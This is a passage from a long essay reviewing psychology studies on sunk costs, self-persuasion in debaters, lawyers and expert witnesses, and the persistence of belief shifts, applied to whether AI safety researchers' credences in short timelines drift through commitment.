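In the plane story, the company that has spent 90% of the budget has also finished 90% of the work. People may want to complete something they have nearly finished, whatever it has cost. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied money spent and work completed separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*.

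In their second experiment, 226 business students imagined a project that had already cost either 1 million or 9 million dollars and was either 10% or 90% complete. The students rated how likely they would be to approve spending the next million.

| | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million dollars spent | 40% | 59% |
| 9 million dollars spent | 39% | 58% |

Being close to completion raised willingness to continue by nearly 20 points, while the money already spent had no effect. In an earlier experiment with 582 students, the same was true of willingness to spend the next million. Those students were more willing to commit the whole remaining budget when more had already been spent, but there was also less left to commit.

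Conlon and Garland also asked how much of a threat the competitor's product was, one of the few questions in this research about the world outside the project. Past spending did not affect the answer in either experiment. In the first experiment, students whose project was only 10% complete saw the competitor as more threatening than other students did, but in the second the difference was small and not significant.

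A safety researcher's commitment rarely has a clear endpoint like the plane's. A researcher may insist on finishing a paper or a containment test just because it is 90% complete, but nobody can be 90% of the way through preparing for a scenario that may never arrive. Wanting to finish could explain why someone stays on a project for a few more months, but it has little to do with how probable they think the scenario is.

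People's answers to these stories may also not fully reflect what they would do. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* points out that researchers have mostly studied the bias by asking people to predict actions, and that someone who imagines driving through a storm to use a basketball ticket doesn't face the storm. The effect on hypothetical decisions is dependable. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked 36 samples of people a similar question about a football ticket and again found that those who had paid for the ticket were more inclined to go. This result supports the tendency to persist, but it doesn't show whether people who have paid become surer of anything, because the study didn't test that.

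Knowing about sunk costs may reduce their effect, but not reliably. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, both on the same weekend. About a third chose the more expensive trip although they expected to enjoy it less, and the share was almost the same whether or not they had taken economics. Tan and Yates (1995), in *Sunk Cost Effects*, found that instruction in the relevant economic principles significantly reduced the effect under some conditions. AI safety researchers often know those principles well. If that knowledge helps them, it should help them drop bad projects, but someone who applies the principles perfectly can still have an inflated credence in the scenario behind the project.

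### Good reasons to carry on

Continuing after an investment is sometimes the right choice. A person who has waited half an hour for a bus may be right to wait longer, because the bus is probably closer than it was. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison made good use of a sunk cost when his lamp factory was running below capacity. Because the plant was already there, he could raise production by 25% while adding only 2% to his costs. He sold the extra lamps in Europe below their average cost and still made money. His past spending was a reason to make more lamps only because it had lowered the cost of each additional one.

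Training can do the same for a researcher. Suppose Leila spent three years learning to design containment systems, and began with a 15% credence in short timelines and a leverage of only 2. A year of containment work was then worth 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 units, while a year of work on a slower world was worth 0.85, so she should not have started. If the training has made her three times as productive at containment and no better at anything else, another year of containment work is now worth 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 units, slightly more than 0.85. She should therefore continue, even though her credence is still 15%.

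To check whether she is continuing for this reason, Leila can imagine that she woke up with her present skills without having invested anything in them. If she would still choose containment work, she isn't staying because of the sunk cost. But no one, including Leila, should infer from her decision to stay that she has a high credence, because her training has lowered the credence needed to justify the work from 33% to 14%.

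Reputation is partly like a skill, because changing subjects can waste it. Officials may listen to a person known for work on short timelines, who would lose that audience by switching to another subject. Reputation also gives people a reason to state estimates they may not believe. Someone who has often argued in public for a high probability may find it embarrassing to give a lower one, as stock analysts may after publishing a forecast. Arkes and Hutzel note that people can raise an estimate to justify a decision either to themselves or to others, and that their experiments don't show which is happening. Survey answers have the same limitation, since a researcher may say 30% to protect a reputation or because they have come to believe it. In the first case the researcher's belief hasn't drifted, but the answer is just as misleading to anyone who relies on it.

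### Which probability would move

The airline president had to judge whether the plane would succeed, and the bettor whether the horse would win. A safety researcher could be committed to several different claims: that timelines are short, that a catastrophe will happen, or that the work will help prevent one. The consequences of growing more confident depend on the claim.

Suppose Leila holds these views:

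- Short timelines have a 15% probability.
- If timelines are short, her containment work has a 30% chance of succeeding.
- If timelines are short, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if her work fails and 20% if it succeeds.
- If timelines are longer, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and her work makes no difference.

One person could hardly expect to halve the risk, but large numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. If timelines are short, the chance of catastrophe is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%. Overall, it is 0.15 × 34% + 0.85 × 10% = 13.6%.

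Now let one of her credences rise by as much as the estimates for the radar-blank plane did, which multiplied the odds by 1.35.

| What rises | Short timelines | Work succeeds if timelines are short | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 30% | 13.6% |
| Confidence in her work | 15% | 37% | 13.4% |
| Credence in short timelines | 19% | 30% | 14.6% |
| Credence in catastrophe | 15% | 30% | 17.5% |

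The plane experiments most resemble the second row, where Leila becomes surer of her project and therefore slightly less worried about catastrophe. Her mistake is the opposite of the one that critics of AI safety usually have in mind. In the last row, she thinks catastrophe more likely but keeps both her other credences, which is consistent only if she has also raised her estimate of how dangerous AI would be under short timelines, longer ones or both.

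Leila's confidence in her work could spread to the scenario in one way. She may care less about whether her system would work if needed than about whether it will turn out to have mattered. For it to matter, timelines have to be short and the system has to succeed, which by her estimates has a probability of 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%. Multiplying the odds by 1.35 gives about 6%. She can reach that by raising either the chance of success from 30% to 40% or the chance of short timelines from 15% to 20%. The plane and racetrack studies don't show which she would choose. The first seems easier, because she knows her own system well and few people could contradict her about it, whereas her colleagues also have opinions about timelines.

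Other commitments are bets on the scenario itself. Someone who has published a forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 will be right only if it arrives by then, and someone who has stopped saving for retirement will regret it unless something makes the savings pointless. Both are in much the same position as a bettor who has just placed a bet, so the racetrack findings, if sound, are a reason to expect them to become more confident in the scenario. A researcher who does both kinds of work could become more confident of short timelines by publishing forecasts and less worried about catastrophe by building safeguards.

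### Precautions and perceived risk

Brewer and colleagues (2004), in *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, followed people who could be vaccinated against Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Those who thought they were at high risk were more likely to get the vaccine, and people who got it then thought their risk was lower. They went from worry to action, as Soares and the others in the first examples describe, but acting reduced their worry instead of increasing it.

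People who have had a working vaccine are right to lower their estimate of their risk, and the same reasoning applies to Leila. Before she decided to work on containment, she should have put the probability of catastrophe at 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 10% = 14.5%. Once she expects to do the work, 13.6% is correct. If her assumptions are right, she has lowered the risk itself, so the fall in her estimate isn't belief drift.

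The comparison with vaccination has limits. Trials have measured how well vaccines protect the people who take them, but one researcher's work changes the risk to the whole world by a very small, unmeasured amount. A researcher who felt as reassured as a newly vaccinated patient would badly overestimate their own influence. Researchers may instead feel no reassurance, because working on a danger means reading about it every day.

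Even a justified fall in someone's estimate of catastrophe can hide drift in their other beliefs. Suppose Leila estimates the chance of catastrophe in a survey before she takes up containment work and again two years later. Over those years, her credence in short timelines rises from 15% to 19% without any evidence for them, and she comes to give her own work a 30% chance of success. Her estimate of catastrophe barely changes, from 14.5% to 14.6%. Asking her separately about short timelines, about catastrophe if nobody does her kind of work, and about whether that work will succeed would reveal the drift.

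## Self-persuasion in debaters, lawyers and expert witnesses

Researchers who work on an AI scenario usually have to argue for it. They describe how a takeover could happen, tell funders why short timelines justify funding and answer sceptics at conferences. Self-persuasion, or arguing oneself into a position, could raise their credence in the scenario even if they feel no conflict, have made no sacrifice and have invested nothing. The evidence for it is stronger than for the other mechanisms, and includes shifts in the probabilities people assign to facts about the world.

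### How arguing could change a belief

One explanation is that someone who has to defend a position looks harder for reasons that support it, finds more of them, and then judges the question by the reasons that come to mind. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that people reason largely to persuade others and persuade themselves as a by-product.

Suppose six considerations bear on short timelines, three for and three against, and each is strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. A researcher who starts with 15% credence in short timelines and weighs all six should stay at 15%. A researcher who is writing a paper in favour may find all three supporting considerations but only one of the opposing ones. One supporting consideration then cancels the opposing one, and the other two multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which raises the credence to 28%. All four considerations are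 real evidence, but the researcher is wrong to treat them as a fair sample after searching mainly on one side.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers offered a different explanation, that people deceive themselves to be more convincing. A speaker who believes what he is saying has no doubts to hide and is less likely to give himself away by seeming nervous. If this explanation is right, a person's belief could shift as soon as they know what they will have to argue, before they have thought of any arguments.

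Neither process requires the conflict that drives cognitive dissonance. Arguing for a position can give people an opinion they didn't have or strengthen one they already held. Speakers still have the arguments in mind even if they had a good excuse for making them, which fits the 39-laboratory replication, where choice had no effect.

Self-persuasion also differs from the effect of repetition, in which a claim seems truer as it becomes familiar. Repetition affects belief in the repeated claim, but people who have thought up reasons for a position may also change their minds about related claims they have never heard.

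### Debaters who drew a side at random

Debating competitions are a good place to test for self-persuasion because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. A difference between the two sides' beliefs therefore can't be explained by debaters choosing the side they already agreed with. The debaters also know the assignment is random, so they have no reason to think they got their side because it was right.

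In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in person and two online. The debaters had been competing for more than two years on average. In each round, they learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. The 19 motions covered subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union and the funding of geoengineering.

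The debaters answered questions after preparing but before anyone had spoken, and again after the debate. They estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true, for example that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the probability that the side in favour of the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. Their own debate didn't count, so they could not justify a high figure by their own skill. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

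Debaters had a better chance of winning a cash prize if they gave accurate probabilities. A debater who gave a statement a 70% probability had a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Under this rule, people do best by reporting what they really believe.

The two sides held the same factual beliefs before the competition began. These gaps opened once the debaters had a side to argue.

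| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate | Gap before, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points | 0.26 |
| Probability that the side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) | 0.23 |
| Charity, on a scale with nine steps | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps | 0.05 |

The sides differed by 7.2 percentage points, so the average debater moved only about 3.6 points from a neutral position. At the online competitions, the adjudicators answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between those of the two sides. Schwardmann and colleagues concluded that both sides had moved by about the same amount.

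Moving from 50% to 53.6% takes evidence that is about 1.16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Equally strong evidence would move a researcher from 15% to 17%. The same size of effect in the other direction would move a colleague who argued the opposite side from 15% to 13%.

The shift is small, but it is a shift in probability, which most of the experiments on dissonance and effort did not measure. The debaters argued about what governments and organisations should do, not about whether the factual statements were true, but their beliefs about the facts still shifted. A researcher who argues only that short timelines deserve more funding might therefore come to think short timelines are more likely.

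The charity results were weaker. Before the debate, there was a reliable gap at in-person competitions but not at online ones, where the charity question came last and supervision was looser. The factual shift also varied between motions, from close to zero on some to more than three times the average on the use of private military companies against terrorism. We can't predict from these results how large the shift would be on a motion about AI timelines.

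### Counterarguments and larger prizes

The debate did not clearly bring the two sides' beliefs together, even though both sides heard the same arguments. The debaters took in what their opponents said. At the online competitions, the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only from 7.2 points to 5.1, a change that could easily be due to chance, and the gap in confidence did not narrow at all. Online debaters answered the factual questions again at the end of the qualifying rounds, and about 80% of the post-debate gap remained on the second day.

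Opinions did converge where the debaters had no side to defend. Before the debate, those whose politics fitted the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that supported it. This political gap fell to 1.4 points afterwards. Good counterarguments seem to affect people less when their task is to rebut them.

Schwardmann and colleagues set the prize for some online questions at 5 euros and for others at 50 to test whether more money would narrow the gaps. The larger prize made almost no difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one, but this difference was not statistically significant. According to the published summary, the effects are robust to a tenfold increase in incentives, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial reduction.

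The larger prize also gave debaters little reason to be careful. Under the scoring rule, the cost of an inaccurate belief depends on the square of the error, so a shift of 3.6 points lowers the chance of winning by only about 0.13 percentage points. That is worth 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros and less than 1 cent when it is 5. Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost at 2 euros for the larger prize because the debaters' answers were less accurate than the adjudicators', but the adjudicators may have known more about the topics.

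The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating and 4 points among the others. Confidence showed no such difference. Experience may not be what reduced the gap, since people who are good at separating argument from belief might be more likely to stay in debating. Debaters showed the bias even though people in their community knew about it. Adjudicators, most of whom have long experience of debating, expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online competitions, close to the actual figure of 7.8.

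### Why laboratory effects are larger

Earlier laboratory experiments had found much larger shifts. In some, students represented one side in a fictitious trial or wage dispute and then judged what settlement would be fair. In others, people recommended an investment for a commission or tried to persuade someone that they had done well in a test. The effects in the studies that Schwardmann and colleagues used for comparison averaged 0.87 standard deviations, while their own three measures averaged 0.18, about a fifth as large. Without the charity measure, their average would be 0.25, or 28% of the laboratory figure.

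They suggest that journals may have published mainly the large effects, and that experimenters may have chosen topics with plenty of room for bias. One replication supports the view that the early figures were too high. Babcock and colleagues found effects of 1.09 and 0.93 in a 1995 experiment with a fictitious trial. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated it, they found 0.65 and 0.39.

### Searching for reasons or believing in order to convince

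The debating data give some support to both explanations of self-persuasion. After preparing, debaters could list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. These percentages are uncertain because nobody randomly assigned the imbalance. Debaters who had already come to believe in their side may have thought of arguments for it more easily.

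If people believe things in order to convince others, believing should make them more convincing. Debaters scored slightly higher when what they believed before the competition happened to match the side they drew, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Law students showed the opposite pattern. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) found that legal writing instructors rated the students who were most overconfident in their side as worse advocates. Weak students may be both overconfident and poor at arguing, so this doesn't show that belief makes people worse advocates. The debating analysis avoids that problem by comparing each debater's scores across several debates, but its evidence that belief helps is only tentative, and a one-sided search remains the simpler explanation.

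### Law students in moot court

Practising lawyers tend to be too confident in their clients' cases, but they also choose their employers, clients and areas of law. Eigen and Listokin avoided this self-selection by studying moot court competitions, in which students argue an imaginary appeal for a side they have not chosen. Over two years at four American law schools, the students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had represented. By then they had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case.

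The effect can appear in far less than 30 hours. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading law schools. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case. One student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one played a judge. Most had learned their role less than an hour earlier. Afterwards, each student predicted who would win.

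Half of the students who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. The gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups of students is not directly comparable with the 7 points among debaters, because it is a difference in how many students predicted a government win. A student whose estimate of one side's chances moves from 48% to 52% changes their prediction after a very small change in belief. Spamann notes that the result is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

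In one of the six semesters, students received their roles five days before the exercise instead of on the same day. The gap between the sides was almost the same, at 29 points. This and the similar results after 30 hours of work suggest that the bias appears quickly and then doesn't grow much. If that holds for researchers, someone who has argued for short timelines for five years may not be much more biased than someone who started last month. But the evidence is limited, because the semesters also differed in other ways and students weren't randomly assigned to shorter or longer preparation.

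### Lawyers who had not yet argued anything

In *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (2020), Melnikoff and Strohminger tested whether merely expecting to argue for someone makes people biased. They ran eight experiments with online workers and two with professional lawyers.

In one experiment, online workers read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzlement. Some read that he was definitely guilty and others that he was definitely innocent. They then learned whether they would defend or prosecute him in a simple game, with 10 dollars for the best players. The workers also read about good and bad things Harrison had done, such as saving a boy from drowning or stealing a credit card, and said whether each reflected his true self. Defenders thought that 77% of the good deeds and 33% of the bad ones did, compared with 48% and 69% for prosecutors. The two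 roles differed in this way whether the workers had been told he was guilty or innocent.

The lawyers, 200 in each experiment, imagined that a client had hired them in a dispute over trade secrets. Half would represent Harrison West, and half the chemical company suing him. In one experiment, the lawyers first wrote about why the role would be fulfilling. In the other, they could enter a lottery for $200 by correctly guessing whether West had stolen the secrets.

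| Average number out of five that reflected West's true self | Good deeds | Bad deeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment task, lawyers for West | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Fulfilment task, lawyers for the company | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Lottery for accuracy, lawyers for West | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Lottery for accuracy, lawyers for the company | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The lawyers' role affected their view of West in both experiments, though less than half as much in the lottery experiment. The promise of money for accuracy may have made them more careful, but the experiments also differed in the writing task and in how much the lawyers read about the case. In the experiment with the fulfilment task, the lawyers never argued for either side, so they did not need to produce arguments to become biased. This fits a one-sided search less well than it fits the idea of believing in order to convince others, although some lawyers may have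 started planning their case in their heads.

The question about West's true self has no right answer, which leaves plenty of room for bias, and answering it is very different from estimating the probability of an event. Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 16% of participants across the ten experiments for failing attention checks (Melnikoff, 2020, *Reporting Summary*). Some of those checks were about the role the participant had been given, so the exclusions may have removed people who didn't take the role seriously. The average effect among all participants could therefore be smaller.

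### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Expert witnesses are closer to researchers than lawyers are, because courts listen to them on the understanding that their opinion won't depend on who hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether this holds with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They recruited experienced professionals by offering a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders in return for doing paid consulting work.

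Each expert reviewed the same four case files and scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Experts on the prosecution's side rated the offenders as more dangerous. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect dramatic and says it was much larger on the measure that depended more on the expert's own judgement.

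These experts weren't preparing speeches, so loyalty to an employer may explain the result better than self-persuasion does. They also had no prize for accuracy, so some may have given the scores they thought their side wanted without changing their minds.

The difference between the two measures matters for surveys of AI researchers. A question about "AGI by the end of 2027, as defined in this list of tests" leaves less to judgement than one about "a serious risk of takeover". If researchers resemble forensic experts, their answers to the second question will depend more on who employs them.

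### How closely researchers resemble advocates

Everyone in the room knew that the debaters' positions had been assigned at random. That gave the debaters an even better excuse for what they were about to say than the leverage argument gives a researcher, but their beliefs still shifted. So the leverage argument probably offers little protection against self-persuasion, even if it prevents dissonance and gives people no reason to infer a belief from their conduct.

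Whether the work involves arguing matters more. A researcher who writes papers claiming that timelines are short is in much the same position as a debater, while one who designs containment measures argues for the scenario only occasionally, perhaps in grant applications.

There are reasons to expect a smaller shift among researchers than among debaters. Many debaters had probably never thought about the Schengen survey, so their first guess was easy to change. A researcher who has considered short timelines for months has a firmer estimate. An advocate's job is to present one side, whereas reviewers and colleagues may criticise a researcher for leaving out the other. Researchers can also read and discuss objections for as long as they like, while debaters hear them for an hour from people they are trying to beat.

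Other differences, however, could make self-persuasion stronger in researchers. The debaters argued a new position every round, often one they would not have chosen. Researchers may defend the same scenario for years, to audiences whose respect and money they need. An effect that appears within an hour and lasts until the next day could fade quickly in people who change sides but persist in people who don't. No experiment described here followed participants long enough to test this.

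### Writing one side or both

Telling people to be neutral doesn't seem to be enough. Some of Spamann's law students, before making their predictions, read a reminder that they had been acting as advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides' predictions was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among students in the same kind of class who did not. Only 51 advocates saw it, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of a large one.

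Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case before negotiating looks more promising. Spamann reports that this eliminated the bias in a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues. Participants who did it also reached agreement more often. They were not lawyers, and their dispute was about facts, so it was more like a disagreement over AI timelines than one over the meaning of a law. This is still weak evidence, because it is a single experiment from a literature with inflated effects.

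Suppose that Nadia writes only threat scenarios, and that Felix has to follow each of his with the best case that it won't happen. Both start with a credence of 15%, and there are three considerations in favour and three against, each of which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Nadia finds all three in favour and one against, so her credence rises to 28%. Felix also finds all three in favour, but because he has to look for reasons against as well, he finds two of those, and his credence rises to 21%. He would have to find the third one against to get back to 15%.

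Writing the case against protects Felix only if he searches properly for objections. If he treats it as a formality, he may produce weak objections that are easy to answer and become more confident than if he had written nothing. He could check his work by asking a sceptic whether they would sign it. Having the sceptic write it would probably help him less, since the debaters heard competent opponents for an hour and barely moved towards their views.

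If Felix's credence shifts mostly because believing a scenario helps him convince others, writing both sides will help less, because he still has to persuade the readers of his threat scenarios. It would then be better to ask for his credence before he knows which side he has to present. Spamann suggests that students who had studied the case neutrally before receiving a role might have formed more neutral expectations and kept them.

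Two-sided writing could also introduce a new error by pulling the writer's estimate towards 50%, whatever the evidence supports. In the two semesters when Spamann tested the reminder, 42% of the students who saw it predicted that the government would win, compared with 24% of those who did not. He suggests that asking for neutrality may have pushed people towards an even split. If writing two cases of equal length has the same effect on Felix, his credence will move from 15% towards 50%, which the exercise was meant to prevent.

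An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning researchers to write a case for short timelines, a case against, both, or something on an unrelated subject, after giving them all the same reading. They would then estimate the probability that each of several AI developments will happen within a few months, including some that most experts think likely and some that most think unlikely. If writing both cases only removes bias, the estimates of the group that wrote both should match those of the group that wrote on an unrelated subject. If it pushes people towards 50%, the group that wrote both should give higher probabilities to the unlikely developments and lower ones to the likely developments than the unrelated-subject group does.

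## Whether the shifts last once evidence arrives

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's views within minutes or hours of the act that was supposed to change them. A researcher may work on a scenario for ten years while evidence about it keeps arriving. A shift of a few percentage points would matter a great deal if it lasted and each further year of work added to it, but hardly at all if it faded within a month.

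### Holidays, jobs and votes

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012), students at University College London rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there. They then made imaginary choices between pairs of destinations, most of which they had rated equally, and rated all 80 again. Their ratings of the destinations they had picked from equally rated pairs rose within minutes and were still higher about three years later. A second group, for whom a computer chose at random, showed no such change.

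The later result comes from only 18 of the 39 students in the first phase, nine from each group. Part of the rise was also the artefact that Chen and Risen had identified, in which a choice reveals a preference that the first rating missed. To check for this, Sharot and colleagues had the second group choose freely at the very end, after all the ratings. The destinations these students chose had already risen in their second ratings, years earlier. The rise was smaller than in the group that had chosen first, which suggests that choosing had some effect of its own. But that comparison used the ratings made minutes after the first choices. For the later ratings, the evidence is mainly that the analysis found no sign of fading, and with nine people in each group it could have missed a good deal.

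Sharot and colleagues also suggest that the students may have remembered how they last rated a place, not that they had chosen it. If so, a shift lasts because people expressed it soon after it happened, and researchers who announce a new probability in their first month in a job could be making their own shift last.

The students' choices were imaginary, so nothing in those three years tested them. People who take a job find out what it is like. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 follow-up of business school graduates by Vroom and Deci, in which experience of the chosen option reduced the extra value people had given it when they chose it, while the options they had turned down stayed devalued. A researcher who chooses a project that assumes short timelines over one that assumes a slower world is in a similar position, since they will soon learn the tedious side of the project they chose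 but little about the one they turned down.

Voting allows a test on a much larger scale. People who have voted for a president have a reason to think well of that president afterwards, but people with strong opinions are also more likely to vote. To separate these effects, Mullainathan and Washington (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, compared young Americans who had been just old enough to vote in a presidential election with others who had been slightly too young. Two years later, opinions of the president were two to three times as polarised among those who had been old enough.

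Elinder (2009), in *Correcting Mistakes*, reports the size of this effect on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between supporters of the president's party and everyone else was about 9 points wider among those who had been old enough to vote. Only about half of them had voted, so if voting caused the whole difference, its effect on the people who voted was about twice as large. But people newly old enough to vote may also follow the campaign more closely or argue about it more with friends, which could harden their opinions even if they don't vote.

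Elinder then made the same comparison in the weeks before the next election. In the American data, four years after the first vote, the gap was only 1.8 points wider among those who had been old enough to vote in the first election, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 9. Sweden held elections every three years until 1994 and every four after that, and at least about four in five first-time voters took part. The gap there was slightly narrower among those who had been old enough, and the confidence interval excludes a widening of more than about 6 points.

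The effect's apparent fading between the second year and the next election could be chance, because the American interval reaches almost to the 9 points found at two years. The Swedish estimate is more precise, but nobody had measured Swedish opinions halfway between elections, so the effect may never have existed there.

Elinder offers two explanations for the fading, if it is real. Opinions may gradually return to where they would have been anyway, or people may keep a flattering view of their choice until they have to act on it again, and only then admit a mistake. The American figures don't fit a steady decline well. A fall from 9.3 points to 1.8 in two years means losing about 55% of the effect each year. At that rate, the effect on election day would have been 47 points, which is implausibly large on a 100-point scale. Either the figures are too noisy to interpret, or people correct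 their views mostly when a new decision is close. In the second case, a researcher would be most likely to revise an inflated credence when a grant or contract comes up for renewal.

### How drift could build up

A simple model shows why the speed of correction matters so much. Suppose that each year of commitment adds an amount b to a researcher's log-odds, and that evidence removes a share k of the error that had built up by the start of that year. Then

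new error = (1 − k) × old error + b.

For a researcher who starts at a warranted 15%, the error grows by b every year without limit if k is zero. If k is above zero, the error levels off at b/k, where evidence removes as much each year as commitment adds. With b at 0.2 and k at 0.5, it levels off at 0.4.

| Credence | No correction (k = 0) | Weak correction (k = 0.1) | Strong correction (k = 0.5) |
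|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| After 5 years | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| After 10 years | 57% | 39% | 21% |
| In the long run | Approaches 100% | 57% | 21% |

All three researchers look the same after one year, so a one-year study would find no difference between them. After ten years, one thinks the scenario is more likely than not and another has barely changed their estimate, although their work pushed them equally hard toward believing it throughout.

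The values of b and k are invented. A yearly push of 0.2 equals the effect of evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. This is close to the shift among debaters who had just drawn a side. But nobody has shown that such a push repeats every year, and the studies of law students and of sunk costs suggest it doesn't, since extra preparation and extra spending added little or nothing.

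If commitment raises the researcher's credence only once, at the start, the drift stays small. The credence rises from 15% to 18% in the first year. It then stays at 18% with no correction, or falls back to 16% a year later with k at 0.5. Serious drift therefore requires repeated pushes, perhaps because the researcher writes a new paper in favour of the scenario every few months, and feedback too weak to undo them.

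### The flood that did not come

The best-known account of how committed people respond to contrary evidence suggests that k can even be negative, so that evidence against a belief strengthens it. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed that extraterrestrials, writing through her hand, had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre and one of her two most important followers, lost his job for promoting these beliefs. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

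No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now called the newspapers themselves. The psychologists concluded that deeply committed people with other believers around them will keep a belief that events have refuted and try harder to convert others.

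Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against UFO magazines of the period and the psychologists' own notes, which had recently become available among Festinger's papers. He found that the group had been recruiting all along. For example, a magazine printed Laughead's first announcement in September 1954, although according to *When Prophecy Fails* none of its more than fifty recipients appears to have published it. According to the notes, Laughead also pressed five visiting boys, before the predicted date, to accept that they were among the 144,000 who would be saved.

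The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a companion spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman, and the book describes this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after a first rescue had failed to arrive, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the new effort to win converts.

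The belief did not last long either. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and found the group leaderless. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up in person. The group broke up, but Martin went on channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends or describes the prediction.

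Kelly's most damaging finding is that the psychologists helped produce the behaviour they reported. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and left the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin then cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

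Laughead was trying to steady a friend who had begged him for reassurance, and people in that position often express more certainty than they feel. His reply vividly describes sunk commitment, but this context makes it weaker evidence that people keep believing because they have given up too much to stop.

Some of Kelly's evidence is open to question. Martin had left the Chicago area under threat of being sent to a mental hospital, which gave her a good reason to play down the prophecy in public whatever she believed. Her silence about it in later books is weak evidence of what she thought in January 1955. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Kelly also maintains that the psychologists knew their main claims were false. The notes show that they knew about the earlier recruiting and their own interference, but they could still have believed their conclusion.

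The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports a reply from Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs. He accepts that the study was unethical but thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. Dorothy Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general after the prophecy failed, and Gulyas doubts that flaws in this one study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance much. He is right that the theory never depended on this study alone, since its support comes mainly from laboratory experiments, which have separate problems.

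The two men disagree more about which belief to count than about the facts. Belief in the flood predicted for December 1954 did not last, but the belief that extraterrestrials were sending messages did, and the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 because a different psychic had told them to expect it. Kelly argues that only the specific prophecy matters, because that is what was refuted when the date passed without a flood, and he has a point by the book's own standard.

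Belief drift can persist after a specific forecast fails. A researcher who has forecast AGI by the end of 2027 could drop that claim on 1 January 2028 and still be too confident that AGI is only a few years away. Martin's remark that she had never really expected a physical rescue suggests another way correction can fail. If someone revises their memory of the forecast along with the forecast itself, they have no mistake to learn from. A written record like the one Ines kept guards against this.

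### Other groups, other dates

Later researchers mostly failed to find the pattern described in *When Prophecy Fails*. Kelly lists several of their studies. Hardyck and Braden (1962) observed a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse did not happen, and found neither lasting conviction nor a push for converts. Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have announced several dates, found that each failure set back their efforts to win converts.

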